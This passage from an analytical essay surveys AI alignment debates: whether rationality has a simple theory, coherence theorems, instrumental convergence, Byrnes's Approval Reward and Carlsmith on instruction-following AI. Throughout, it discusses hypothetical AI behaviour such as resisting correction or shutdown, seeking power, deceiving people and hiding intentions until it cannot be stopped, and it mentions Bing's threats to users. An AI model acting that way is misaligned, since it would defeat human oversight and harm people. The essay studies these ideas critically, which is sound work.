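Hamkins's dissolution does well on some of the earlier tests. It explains why mathematicians can imagine the hypothesis as true or as false, and it identifies the assumption that made them expect a single answer. Einstein similarly kept two principles by giving up absolute simultaneity. But experiments supported Einstein's principles and confirmed his predictions, while no theorem yet shows that there are many universes of sets rather than one. Woodin can accept every theorem about forcing and still regard the different universes as useful models within the real one.

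Hamkins's view may also deny definite answers to questions that have them. If every consistent description of sets describes an equally real universe, the same reasoning seems to apply to whole numbers, since the standard axioms leave some statements about them undecided too. Most mathematicians are much surer that statements about whole numbers have definite answers than that the continuum hypothesis does. Hamkins is willing to question that certainty. Someone who accepts his view of the continuum hypothesis but isn't willing to question arithmetic would have to explain why statements stop having definite answers somewhere between the two, and set theorists disagree about where.

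## The alignment dispute over whether rationality has a simple theory

Set theorists disagree about which mathematical questions have definite answers, and alignment researchers have had a similar disagreement about rationality. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, in work usually called agent foundations. Supporters thought researchers would need such a theory to make powerful AI safe. Critics doubted that the theory existed, or that it would help with the neural networks people were building.

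In September 2018 Richard Ngo, a critic who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested that the two sides' underlying disagreement was over "realism about rationality", an outlook in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. In the long exchange that followed, the participants rejected this as the crux, looked for a better one and split Ngo's concept in two. Ngo changed sides years later.

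### Momentum and fitness

An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove general results about it. Fitness is roughly an organism's tendency to leave descendants. Ngo pointed out that biologists need this concept but cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. A polar bear's fitness depends on its whole body and genome, and on the ice and seals around it. Ngo didn't expect further research to produce such an equation, because he thought fitness itself was too complicated for one.

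If intelligence is like momentum, a short theory could describe every intelligent system, including machines nobody has built yet, so it makes sense to look for the theory early. Ngo associated this outlook with other beliefs, for instance that there is an ideal way to make decisions and that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct. If intelligence is like fitness, engineers would learn little about any particular machine from a general theory, and more from experimenting on real ones.

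One reader defended the search for a simple theory by imagining two groups of early astronomers. One group assumes that planets move in circles because a circle is the simplest shape. The other says that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Ngo accepted this about planets but imagined investors having the same argument about why some start-ups succeed. He argued that the investors who experiment would make progress while the others wrote elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. Each had picked a field that suited his own view, so the analogies could not show which kind of field the study of intelligence is.

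Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argued that brains are messy partly because of evolutionary accidents, and that an abstract theory of intelligence could still be simple. Another reader replied that good algorithms are often messy too. The simple way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more complicated. If minds are like this, the best ones may be the hardest to describe. Kosoy answered that the simple method is good enough if you only need the number of steps to be bounded by some power of n. She expected a theory of intelligence to resemble complexity theory, which engineers can use to learn what guarantees are possible, but not to find the best algorithm. If she is right, the theory could be simple even if the best machines are complicated.

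### A crux that the other side rejected

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in a later review of Ngo's essay that realism about rationality was not his crux and that people who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He thought the essay might well have made the discussion worse, because it had convinced many readers that this was the main disagreement.

Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it. Biologists find fitness useful even though nobody can calculate it exactly for a real animal. Demski compared MIRI's project to inventing the theory of evolution, which explains why so many different animals have features in common. Realism about rationality could hardly be his crux (a belief that would change his mind if he gave it up), since he didn't hold it.

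His denial counted against Ngo's proposal, but people can be wrong about what their views depend on. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, therefore looked at what MIRI had chosen to work on. He thought its choices made sense only if its researchers were unusually confident of three things: that they could learn much more about ideal agents, that this would help people build AI systems they understood better, and that the help would come in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. The best argument he could find for believing all three was realism about rationality.

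Demski replied that he was pessimistic about the third too. He worked on the theory anyway because he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without it, and because he thought he could contribute most there. He accepted that engineers might build very capable systems "blindly", by adding computing power and enough tricks, but he didn't think they could align such systems with high confidence.

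A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of arriving in time and would guarantee success if it did. The work then raises the overall chance of success by

0.10 × probability of failure without the theory

If alignment has a 90% chance of succeeding without the theory, the work adds 1 percentage point to that chance, but if it has a 10% chance, the work adds 9. Two people can therefore agree about how likely a theory is and still disagree about whether to look for one. Demski's refusal was useful because it led Shah to ask for his reasons, which depended heavily on how badly Demski expected other approaches to go.

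#### The choice of comparison

Realism about rationality did affect the research interests of Daniel Filan, who was then studying AI and did not work at MIRI. He expected a theory of rationality under limited computing power to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He said that if he came to doubt this, he would become more interested in experiments on neural networks and less interested in the mathematics of learning.

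Demski couldn't see why so much should depend on whether rationality was like electromagnetism or like fitness. Filan explained that he had been imagining a much messier alternative, in which theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism or of why England industrialised first. Demski agreed that this would make a big difference. He had already suggested that Ngo should have contrasted momentum with something from social psychology, such as the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present.

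Whether Demski and Filan disagreed about the importance of "realism" depended on what they were comparing it with. Demski found it encouraging to call rationality "like fitness" because evolutionary biology contains a lot of useful mathematics, but Ngo found the same comparison discouraging. People who use an analogy to state a crux should ask the other side what they think it implies before arguing about whether it is true.

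### Taking out the word "real"

The same analogy caused another misunderstanding. Shah said that evolution had done much less than physics to help people build things. Another reader thought this was plainly false, given how much the theory of evolution has contributed to biology and medicine. Shah had meant attempts to work out what makes particular animals fit, not the theory of natural selection, and he edited his comment to say so. In his version of the comparison, someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even if the general question of fitness is fascinating.

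Demski also argued that precision and usefulness differ. Astronomy is very precise but has few industrial uses, while medicine is messy and has many. Researchers would therefore have to consider directly whether a theory of rationality would help people build safe machines.

Shah then restated the disagreement without the word "real", much as Chalmers recommends banning a disputed term. He asked whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build many layers of other ideas on top of it. Search engines, for example, rest on programming languages, which rest on machine code, which rests on logic gates. Nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone, but the layers work because each one behaves almost exactly as the layer above requires. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be that precise. Demski liked the new version and accepted it as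 a crux.

Filan objected that people build on imprecise theories all the time. Theories of management help companies become more productive, and the founders of the United States used theories of liberty to design a government. Shah replied that these applications were only one layer above the theory. He thought MIRI's work would need at least two layers, because the theory would first have to change how people did machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce safe AI.

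The number of layers matters because errors accumulate. If each layer is 90% likely to work and the layers fail independently, the chance that ten in a row all work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each layer is 99.9% likely to work, the chance is about 0.99. But Filan pointed out that engineers can design a layer to tolerate failures beneath it, as computers tolerate some faulty transistors. Suppose each layer has three independent parts that are each 90% reliable, and works if at least two of them do. The chance that it works is then

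0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

and the chance that all ten layers work rises to about 0.75. This requires engineers to know roughly how often the parts fail. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would come with useful error estimates, since theories of how neural networks generalise mostly did not.

The new question was clearer, but people still disagreed about it for different reasons. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, breaks Shah's case into three premises: imprecise theories cannot support two or more further layers, real AI systems would be at least that far from MIRI's theories, and those theories will always be imprecise. It suggests, as a guess, that Demski would reject the last premise and that his colleagues Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would reject the first. It also notes that Ngo seemed to doubt that a mathematical theory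 of rationality could exist, whereas Shah doubted that it would help people align AI. An argument that convinced one critic might therefore not convince the other. The page's title begins with "something like" because the participants disagreed even about what the disagreement was.

### Two questions in one

Ngo accepted much of Demski's review and said he had confused understanding how a thing functions with understanding what it is. Researchers can do the first without the second. For example, they could measure how voltage, resistance and current are related before they knew that an electric current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Knowing about electrons then helped them with puzzling cases. Ngo had assumed MIRI was studying how intelligence functions. Demski's review persuaded him that MIRI first wanted to know what intelligence is, which made Demski's objections easier to understand.

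He then replaced realism about rationality with two separate hypotheses. One is about how far general laws can describe the way intelligence works. The other, for which he kept the old name, is about whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, so that it makes sense to speak of a perfectly rational agent.

Someone can believe one hypothesis without the other. Biologists have good mathematical theories of how populations evolve, but "perfect fitness" makes little sense. It is unclear whether a perfectly fit organism would live for ever or have infinitely many children, and in which environment. Ngo thought perfect rationality might be similar. He meant only that some concepts nobody can formalise stop making sense when people extend them too far, not that such concepts are unreal.

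This led Ngo to a more specific criticism of MIRI, that it mostly studied intelligence in the limit, for example through AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He compared this with Einstein's thought experiments about very high speeds. The approach had worked in physics, but he doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms with unlimited lifespans. He mentioned Thomas Malthus as a possible counterexample, because Malthus helped prepare the way for the theory of evolution by working out where population growth leads in the long run.

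Demski partly agreed. He also doubted that perfect rationality was well defined, and thought agent foundations might have paid it too much attention. But he strongly disagreed that this described the whole field. One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, is a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A perfect reasoner would already know the answers, so the method matters only for reasoners with limited computing power, although it still needs an enormous amount of computation. Demski said the field had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from older theories of probability and decision, and was trying to bring it "down to Earth".

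Ngo's distinction dissolved part of the conflict. It explained why each side had found its own view obvious, since Ngo was objecting to a perfect ideal and Demski was defending the search for useful general principles. It also showed that Demski could want a theory without believing in perfect rationality. But several disagreements were left over, and they did not all divide the same people:

| Question | More favourable to agent foundations | Less favourable |
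|---|---|---|
| Is perfect rationality well defined? | Filan expected so | Ngo and Demski doubted it |
| Could a theory support many further layers? | Demski and Filan were hopeful | Shah doubted it |
| Should researchers start from an ideal agent and add limits? | Demski thought this had been fruitful | Ngo thought an incoherent starting point would not lead far |
| How likely is alignment to succeed without the theory? | Demski was very pessimistic | Shah was less so |

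The dispute about where to start affects what a young researcher should spend years on. Demski pointed out that probability theory began with idealised gamblers and became one of the most useful tools in science. Ngo admitted that he had not yet made a thorough argument for his own position. The dissolution is incomplete because it leaves the choice of where to start undecided, but the participants at least learned from it which arguments they still needed to make.

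### Ngo changes his mind

By 2022 Ngo sounded more hopeful about a theory. In episode 13 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), he called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", one whose shape people knew without knowing how it worked. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy, and hoped that intelligence would get a precise theory, as energy, information and computation had. He also saw no reason to avoid the word "intelligence" in the meantime. Size has several dimensions, such as height and weight, but people can still sensibly say that a machine is bigger than a person.

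The dispute resumed in August 2025. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended a mostly mathematical approach to understanding agents and said it was hard even to see how experiments would be relevant at the current stage. A critic objected that people remember the few mathematical ideas that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that did not. The critic suggested that the theory of computation, which Altair had used as a model, might be a rare case of an intuitive idea that mathematicians could formalise neatly, and quoted Ngo's old reply about the planets and the start-ups in support.

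Some weeks later, Ngo wrote in the same discussion that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held a view very close to what he had called rationality realism. He thought researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also agreed with another reader's description of a broad existing field that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability, and he added game theory to it.

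Ngo gave little explanation of what had changed his mind. When asked, he linked to the closest thing to an explanation he had written, and to his argument that researchers should distinguish between science and engineering rather than between alignment and capabilities work. *Defining alignment research* (2024), an essay by Ngo, uses the same distinction. It argues that people don't understand neural networks well enough to say much about how they function, and that the field should support research that explains deep learning in a principled way. This is a reason to want a theory, but it gives no evidence that a simple one exists.

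Ngo said he would have to reread his essay to know how close he had come to the view he once criticised. Someone who heard him speak at a conference on agent foundations reported that he now sees an agent as a coalition of cooperating parts and considers AIXI irrelevant to understanding agency. As far as the listener knew, Ngo had not put these claims in writing. If the report is accurate, he seems to have become much more confident that intelligence is lawlike while still rejecting at least one famous account of the perfect agent. In a more recent post in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo praises a research organisation for taking seriously the idea that there are "deep, principled theories of intelligence" to discover. He also thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics and politics could help with technical alignment. In 2018 he had used the messiness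 of social life as an argument against simple theories.

Ngo had argued publicly for the opposite view, so his change of mind is probably stronger evidence than the continued agreement of a long-standing supporter. But the reader who raised the point about multiplication algorithms moved the other way. That reader once expected a simple theory and lost confidence in it after reading Ngo's 2018 essay. Without a fuller account of Ngo's reasons, others cannot tell whether he found new evidence or weighed the old evidence differently. Nobody in the original exchange had said what results would change their mind, so his reversal did not settle any question the two sides had agreed on.

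Predictions might help more. Altair wants a theory that makes testable claims about current and near-future systems, but had not reached one after more than three years and expected to need several more. In the same discussion, Cole Wyeth reported a small success. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would approximate an idealised prediction method fairly well, and they apparently did. The method favours simple patterns and is part of AIXI. Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose. A sceptic of agent foundations might have made the same prediction because language models are good at continuing patterns, and would then put the likelihood ratio close to 1.

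## The alignment dispute over whether advanced AI will pursue goals ruthlessly

Supporters and critics of agent foundations also tend to disagree about how a very capable AI would behave. Pessimists expect it to pursue its goals ruthlessly, deceiving people or pushing them aside whenever that helps. Optimists find this strange, because humans and current AI models mostly don't act that way. Steven Byrnes, a pessimist, tried to explain both intuitions in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025).

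The pessimists start by supposing that an AI can found a company and run it for years. It can't do this by acting at random, so it must search for actions that bring about the results it wants. Honesty and kindness will limit that search only if somebody has found a way to make the AI care about them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and power, and an AI that people have switched off or given a new goal will probably not reach its old one. An AI with almost any goal therefore has reasons to seek power and resist correction, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go and cares only about winning. He says nobody knows how to build a superhuman Go player of any other kind.

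The optimists argue from minds that already exist. Humans run companies and plan for decades, yet most keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them. Byrnes estimates that only about 1% of people are sociopaths or something similar. Language models learned from human writing, and they mostly behave decently too. One of Byrnes's readers called the purely ruthless mind a "rare pathological edge case". The optimists conclude that anyone who predicts that the next kind of mind will be ruthless needs very good evidence.

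### The coherence argument

Some pessimists have tried to derive their conclusion from mathematics. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. These pessimists argue that a capable agent must behave this way, because otherwise others could exploit it.

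Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with cocoa, pays a cent for coffee, another for tea and a third for cocoa. It ends up with the drink it started with and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

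Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument like this:

- Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
- Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
- Therefore, it will be possible to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

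People who use the argument usually add that such an AI would seek power and resist being shut down. Rohin Shah disputed this last step, and Thornley disputed the first premise.

#### Every behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah showed how to find a utility function that any behaviour at all maximises. Take a complete description of what an agent would do in every situation. For each history h and action a, let

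U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step. Anything that behaves differently scores less, so the agent maximises U perfectly.

For example, a toy robot makes three turns. It turns left first and then always turns the opposite way from last time. Here are the scores for its actual behaviour and some alternatives:

| Turns | Score at each step | Total |
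|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left (what the robot does) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Right, left, right | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Left, left, right | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Left, left, left | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The robot is a perfect utility maximiser, but it has no plans and no use for power. We can construct a utility function in the same way for the agent that paid three cents to get its cocoa back. That function gives 1 to each of its trades, so by that standard the trades were good ones. We can call them a loss only if we assume the agent cares which drink and how much money it ends up with.

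If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then we cannot predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises one, since both ruthless and harmless agents do. To predict that an AI will seek power, pessimists need the further premise that it cares mainly about future outcomes in the world. Shah argued only that intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI will care about outcomes in this way. He treated the claim that people are likely to build such agents as a separate argument.

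*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but says he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against him. Pessimists can supply the missing premise by pointing to training. Developers often reward AI systems for results, and a system that wastes its resources going in circles gets poor results, so training should favour systems that steer towards outcomes. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how developers train AI systems, which they could change.

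#### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objected that the coherence theorems in the first premise don't exist. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem, so connecting it to them requires showing that an agent who violates an axiom can be exploited.

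Under the axiom of completeness, an agent given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out another possibility. Suppose Hana can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer that option. But she may still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

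A trader might try to exploit Hana by offering her a choice between the album and the egg with a dollar. She has no preference, so she may choose the album. The trader then offers to swap the album for the egg without the dollar. She again has no preference, so she may accept, and she ends up with the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar.

But Hana doesn't have to make the second trade. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the plain egg and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and so never go in circles, and it can foresee the trades and think ahead, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments*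 (2022) defends the other axioms, but Thornley notes that those defences assume completeness. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

Thornley's result removes a proof of the pessimists' view but gives little support to the optimists' view, because an AI could have a preferential gap between eggs and albums and still strictly prefer money to human lives.

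### The Ngo–Yudkowsky conversations

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of long typed conversations to find out why Ngo was so much more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Ngo thought people could build AI that understands the world better than humans do but is much less inclined to act on it. For instance, he expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having any goals outside mathematics. He saw GPT-3, a language model of the time, as some evidence for his view because it could do some reasoning without being much of an agent.

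Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have too much in common to separate easily. Any system that drives red cars well could, with a few changes, drive blue ones. He thought humans prove theorems by reusing the mental abilities they once used to make axes and deal with each other, and that a powerful enough theorem prover would have similar abilities. People who don't know what the skills share will therefore overestimate how easily engineers can separate them.

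Ngo and Yudkowsky made some progress. Yudkowsky granted that a shallow system might prove one very hard theorem by memorising huge numbers of patterns. He also thought an AI of modest general intelligence, trained on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo identified a crux, which was whether AI could speed up alignment research before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this work was among the most dangerous to give an AI, because it requires thinking about how to write AI code and how human minds work.

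Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck on the deep theory behind Yudkowsky's confidence, which Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining to anyone. In exchanges published with the later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism, or planning by expected results, was precise enough to predict anything. If Yudkowsky could not explain it fully, Ngo wanted to see impressive predictions made with it in advance. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong standard, because people trust probability theory without requiring that it lead to a discovery like that of Neptune, which astronomers found using Newton's theory of gravity.

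Shah drafted a summary of the debate that described Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky objected that he had only been answering Ngo's particular questions. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that it is dangerous for AI to choose plans by their consequences, and that people will build AI that does this. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought such AI might well pursue a good enough goal without much special effort from its developers. He also expected AI to improve gradually, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change when systems began to plan in this way. Shah wished more of the debate had been about whether limited AI could do useful alignment research.

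Later events have not settled the dispute. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems without trying to take over the world, much as Ngo expected. But this favours Ngo less than it might seem to, because Yudkowsky had earlier said, when Ngo asked, that his model ruled out very little. Yudkowsky's wager with Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad was a clearer test, but it concerned how soon AI would reach an ability, not what goals it would pursue.

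### Byrnes's account of both intuitions

Byrnes starts by asking why humans aren't ruthless if capable agents are ruthless by default. He thinks his own camp has answered this badly, and he rejects the answer that humans aren't clever or reflective enough.

Byrnes's explanation uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward. He thinks human brains also learn this way, from dozens of innate rewards and penalties, such as pleasure from eating when hungry. One of these innate drives, which he calls Approval Reward, is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if the other person seems pleased and bad if they seem displeased. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where you only imagine what the other person would think, so people take pride in following a rule even when they are alone. Byrnes thinks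 this probably happens thousands of times a day and is so familiar that people can hardly imagine a mind without it.

An ordinary reward would not have this effect. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, which also gives it a reason to deceive them. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to a person's thoughts as well as their visible behaviour, so the brain can reward someone for an admirable desire before they act on it. The biology is still uncertain, because Byrnes's proposal for how the brain does this depends on groups of cells that he has hypothesised.

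He applies the idea to six intuitions that seem natural to most people but wrong to pessimists about AI.

#### Changing one's goals

People usually think it is normal, and often good, for their values to change as they get older. A pessimist expects an AI to resist any change to its values. An AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep that goal, because otherwise it might stop before finding a cure.

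Byrnes attributes the difference to where desires about desires come from. In the AI, they come from the original goal, since wanting a cure is useful for getting one. In humans, he thinks they come mostly from Approval Reward. People want to have desires that their friends and idols would admire. If those friends and idols admire someone who grows and changes, people have no strong reason to keep their present goals. He adds that approval can hold desires in place to some extent, for instance by influencing whom a person admires.

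#### Plans that nobody admires

Humans can also plan far ahead, as pessimists expect AI to do. But Byrnes thinks that people who seem to accept something unpleasant now for a later benefit usually get an immediate reward too. Someone saving for three months to buy a car, in his view, is rewarded right away by pride in the plan and by telling friends about it.

Because most human plans come with such a reward, people become suspicious when they can't see one. Byrnes's example is "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Many people assume the person really wants the salary and status. He thinks the practice has become more common because a community now admires it. Listeners find it just as hard to believe in the AI a pessimist describes, which takes the first step of a plan only because of where the plan leads.

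#### Which kinds of AI would have it

Whether a future AI will have Approval Reward depends, on Byrnes's account, on how people build it.

Language models imitate human writing, so they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans. Optimists take this as a good sign, while many pessimists think the behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work out for itself how to do almost anything humans can.

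He expects AGI to come from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. These systems would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Even a faithful copy of the human mechanism might work differently in an AI that didn't grow up with a human body in a human society.

Finally, researchers in agent foundations study ideal agents that maximise a utility function. As far as Byrnes can tell, Approval Reward doesn't fit into that framework under the usual assumptions.

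Current systems make these cases harder to separate because developers first train a model to imitate human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. One reader pointed out that a model doesn't automatically keep its approval-seeking character through reinforcement learning. Byrnes told a reader that imitation cannot take language models far beyond what humans already know. The new mathematics of 2026 is evidence against his claim if it came mainly from imitation, but much weaker evidence if it came from reinforcement learning.

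### Objections from Byrnes's readers

Some readers thought Approval Reward explained too much. One asked what it would fail to account for if it could account for saving up for a car. Another said their ageing parents had taken up exercise partly for approval and partly because they had come to think it worth doing. Byrnes agreed that people have many other drives, some of which also lead to long-term plans. But the essay gives no way to measure how much of a given plan comes from approval, so it doesn't answer the objection.

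One reader was angry that Byrnes had treated ruthlessness as the natural state of a mind and human kindness as the exception that needed explaining. The only known minds with human-level general intelligence are human, and most of them care about others. The reader also doubted that an AI could understand people well enough to manipulate them without acquiring some empathy. Byrnes replied that sociopaths exist, and that ordinary people have often used their understanding of others to outwit or torture them. He thinks compassion is probably a separate addition to intelligence, since some people lack it and it can switch off in the rest. These examples are good evidence that intelligence can exist without compassion, but they don't show how often that would happen in AI.

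Another reader suggested that a clever agent might arrive at something like Approval Reward by itself, because doing what your community approves of is a sensible rule in an unpredictable world. Byrnes answered that a clever agent also learns when to drop a rule. He usually wears boots in the snow, but because he knows why, he can tell when he doesn't need them. Likewise, an AI that was kind only because kindness usually helped it reach its goals would stop being kind when kindness no longer helped.

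Others expected companies to avoid building frightening systems because customers wouldn't buy them. Byrnes replied that a dangerous AI might hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, and that people build impressive systems even when there is no profit in it.

Some readers also questioned whether Approval Reward would make an AI safe. One asked why a superintelligent AI would care about human opinion any more than humans care whether birds approve of their lunch. Another described gaming the drive by imagining the approval of a fictional character of their own choosing instead of real people, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. Byrnes also has strong concerns of this kind and doesn't claim that Approval Reward would solve the problem.

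### Debunked, dissolved or moved

Byrnes's account partly debunks both intuitions. If he is right, people who have spent their lives among humans would find a ruthless mind hard to imagine, whatever future AI will be like. Pessimists took their idea of a normal agent partly from mathematical models without Approval Reward, which would have suggested ruthlessness whether or not real AI turned out to be ruthless. Byrnes examines his own side's intuition as well, unlike most people who debunk intuitions. But explaining where the intuitions came from does not answer the optimists' evidence from the behaviour of real AI models or the pessimists' argument about searching for results.

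The account also partly dissolves the conflict. It implies that the optimists are right about agents with Approval Reward and the pessimists about agents without it, and Byrnes can explain why each side generalised too far. However, a company about to train a powerful AI still needs to know which kind it will get. Byrnes accepts this, saying his main point is that many disagreements about alignment depend on whether future AI will have something like Approval Reward. He leaves that question open.

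He has therefore moved the dispute to a more specific question. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that an AI has a 10% chance of being ruthless if it has Approval Reward and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that it will have it, and the pessimist 10%. Their credences that it will be ruthless are

optimist: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

pessimist: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

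If an optimist and a pessimist disagree only about whether the AI will have Approval Reward, they would agree completely once they learned whether it did. But many pessimists think that this kind of kindness would break down in a powerful AI. If the pessimist gives a 60% chance of ruthlessness even with Approval Reward, and the optimist gives 10%, learning that the AI had it would leave them that far apart. How much Byrnes has helped depends on which kind of pessimist is more common.

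### Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

Joe Carlsmith questions the assumption, common in both camps, that an AI must have largely human-like motivations to be safe. He does so in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. The essay is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will give AI a tangle of alien drives. At least one of these, they say, will be so open-ended that the AI could always satisfy it better with more matter and energy.

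Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be alien. He grants that an AI which pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would leave a world nearly worthless to humans. But he thinks people need an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, not one they could trust with that much power. Its reasons for refusing may be ones no human would have. Similarly, image classifiers can make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

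The motives that matter most for this are about actions rather than results. Someone who refuses to lie considers whether what they are about to say is a lie. They don't try to minimise the total number of lies, so they will refuse to lie now even if this leads them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions the same way, so that it would obey an order to shut down even though it could then obey no further orders.

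Some people would call such an agent incoherent because it doesn't pursue one fixed utility function over time. Carlsmith replies that its preferences can be consistent at each moment, and that the coherence theorems don't cover whether preferences may change from one moment to the next. He also questions how much such an agent would lose, since charm and energy seem to do far more for a person's success than being impossible to money-pump.

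Carlsmith finds a more practical worry more convincing. Companies will want AI that pursues distant results within limits, for example by making money without breaking the law. The goal and the limits are in tension. If developers stop the AI from lying, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith thinks this is most dangerous when an AI has many easy ways to take over. If it has few, and they might fail, even a modest reluctance could be enough to deter it. He therefore has more hope for AI of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research. Ngo had the same hope in 2021. Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at relying on alien motives in machines smarter than humans.

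He also complains that some pessimists count evidence in only one direction. They treated the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easier. This is a mistake in probability, because if an incident is more likely when alignment is hard, its absence should at least slightly raise one's credence that alignment is easy.

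### Consistent preferences and erratic mistakes

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI models' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. This is roughly what the coherence argument predicts. But a forced choice between two outcomes does not show that an agent lacks a preferential gap between them, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently in a questionnaire may do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

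In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because its answers average 10. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal should make mostly biased errors.

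The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they often showed no improvement or were less coherent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The two results are compatible, since a model can have stable preferences and still carry out a long task erratically. Optimists can take some comfort from the second result, but less than it may seem, because incoherence is a share of the error. It can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and a model that makes few mistakes would also make few in pursuit of a bad goal. Both experiments used language models, which Byrnes thinks are profoundly different from the agents he fears.
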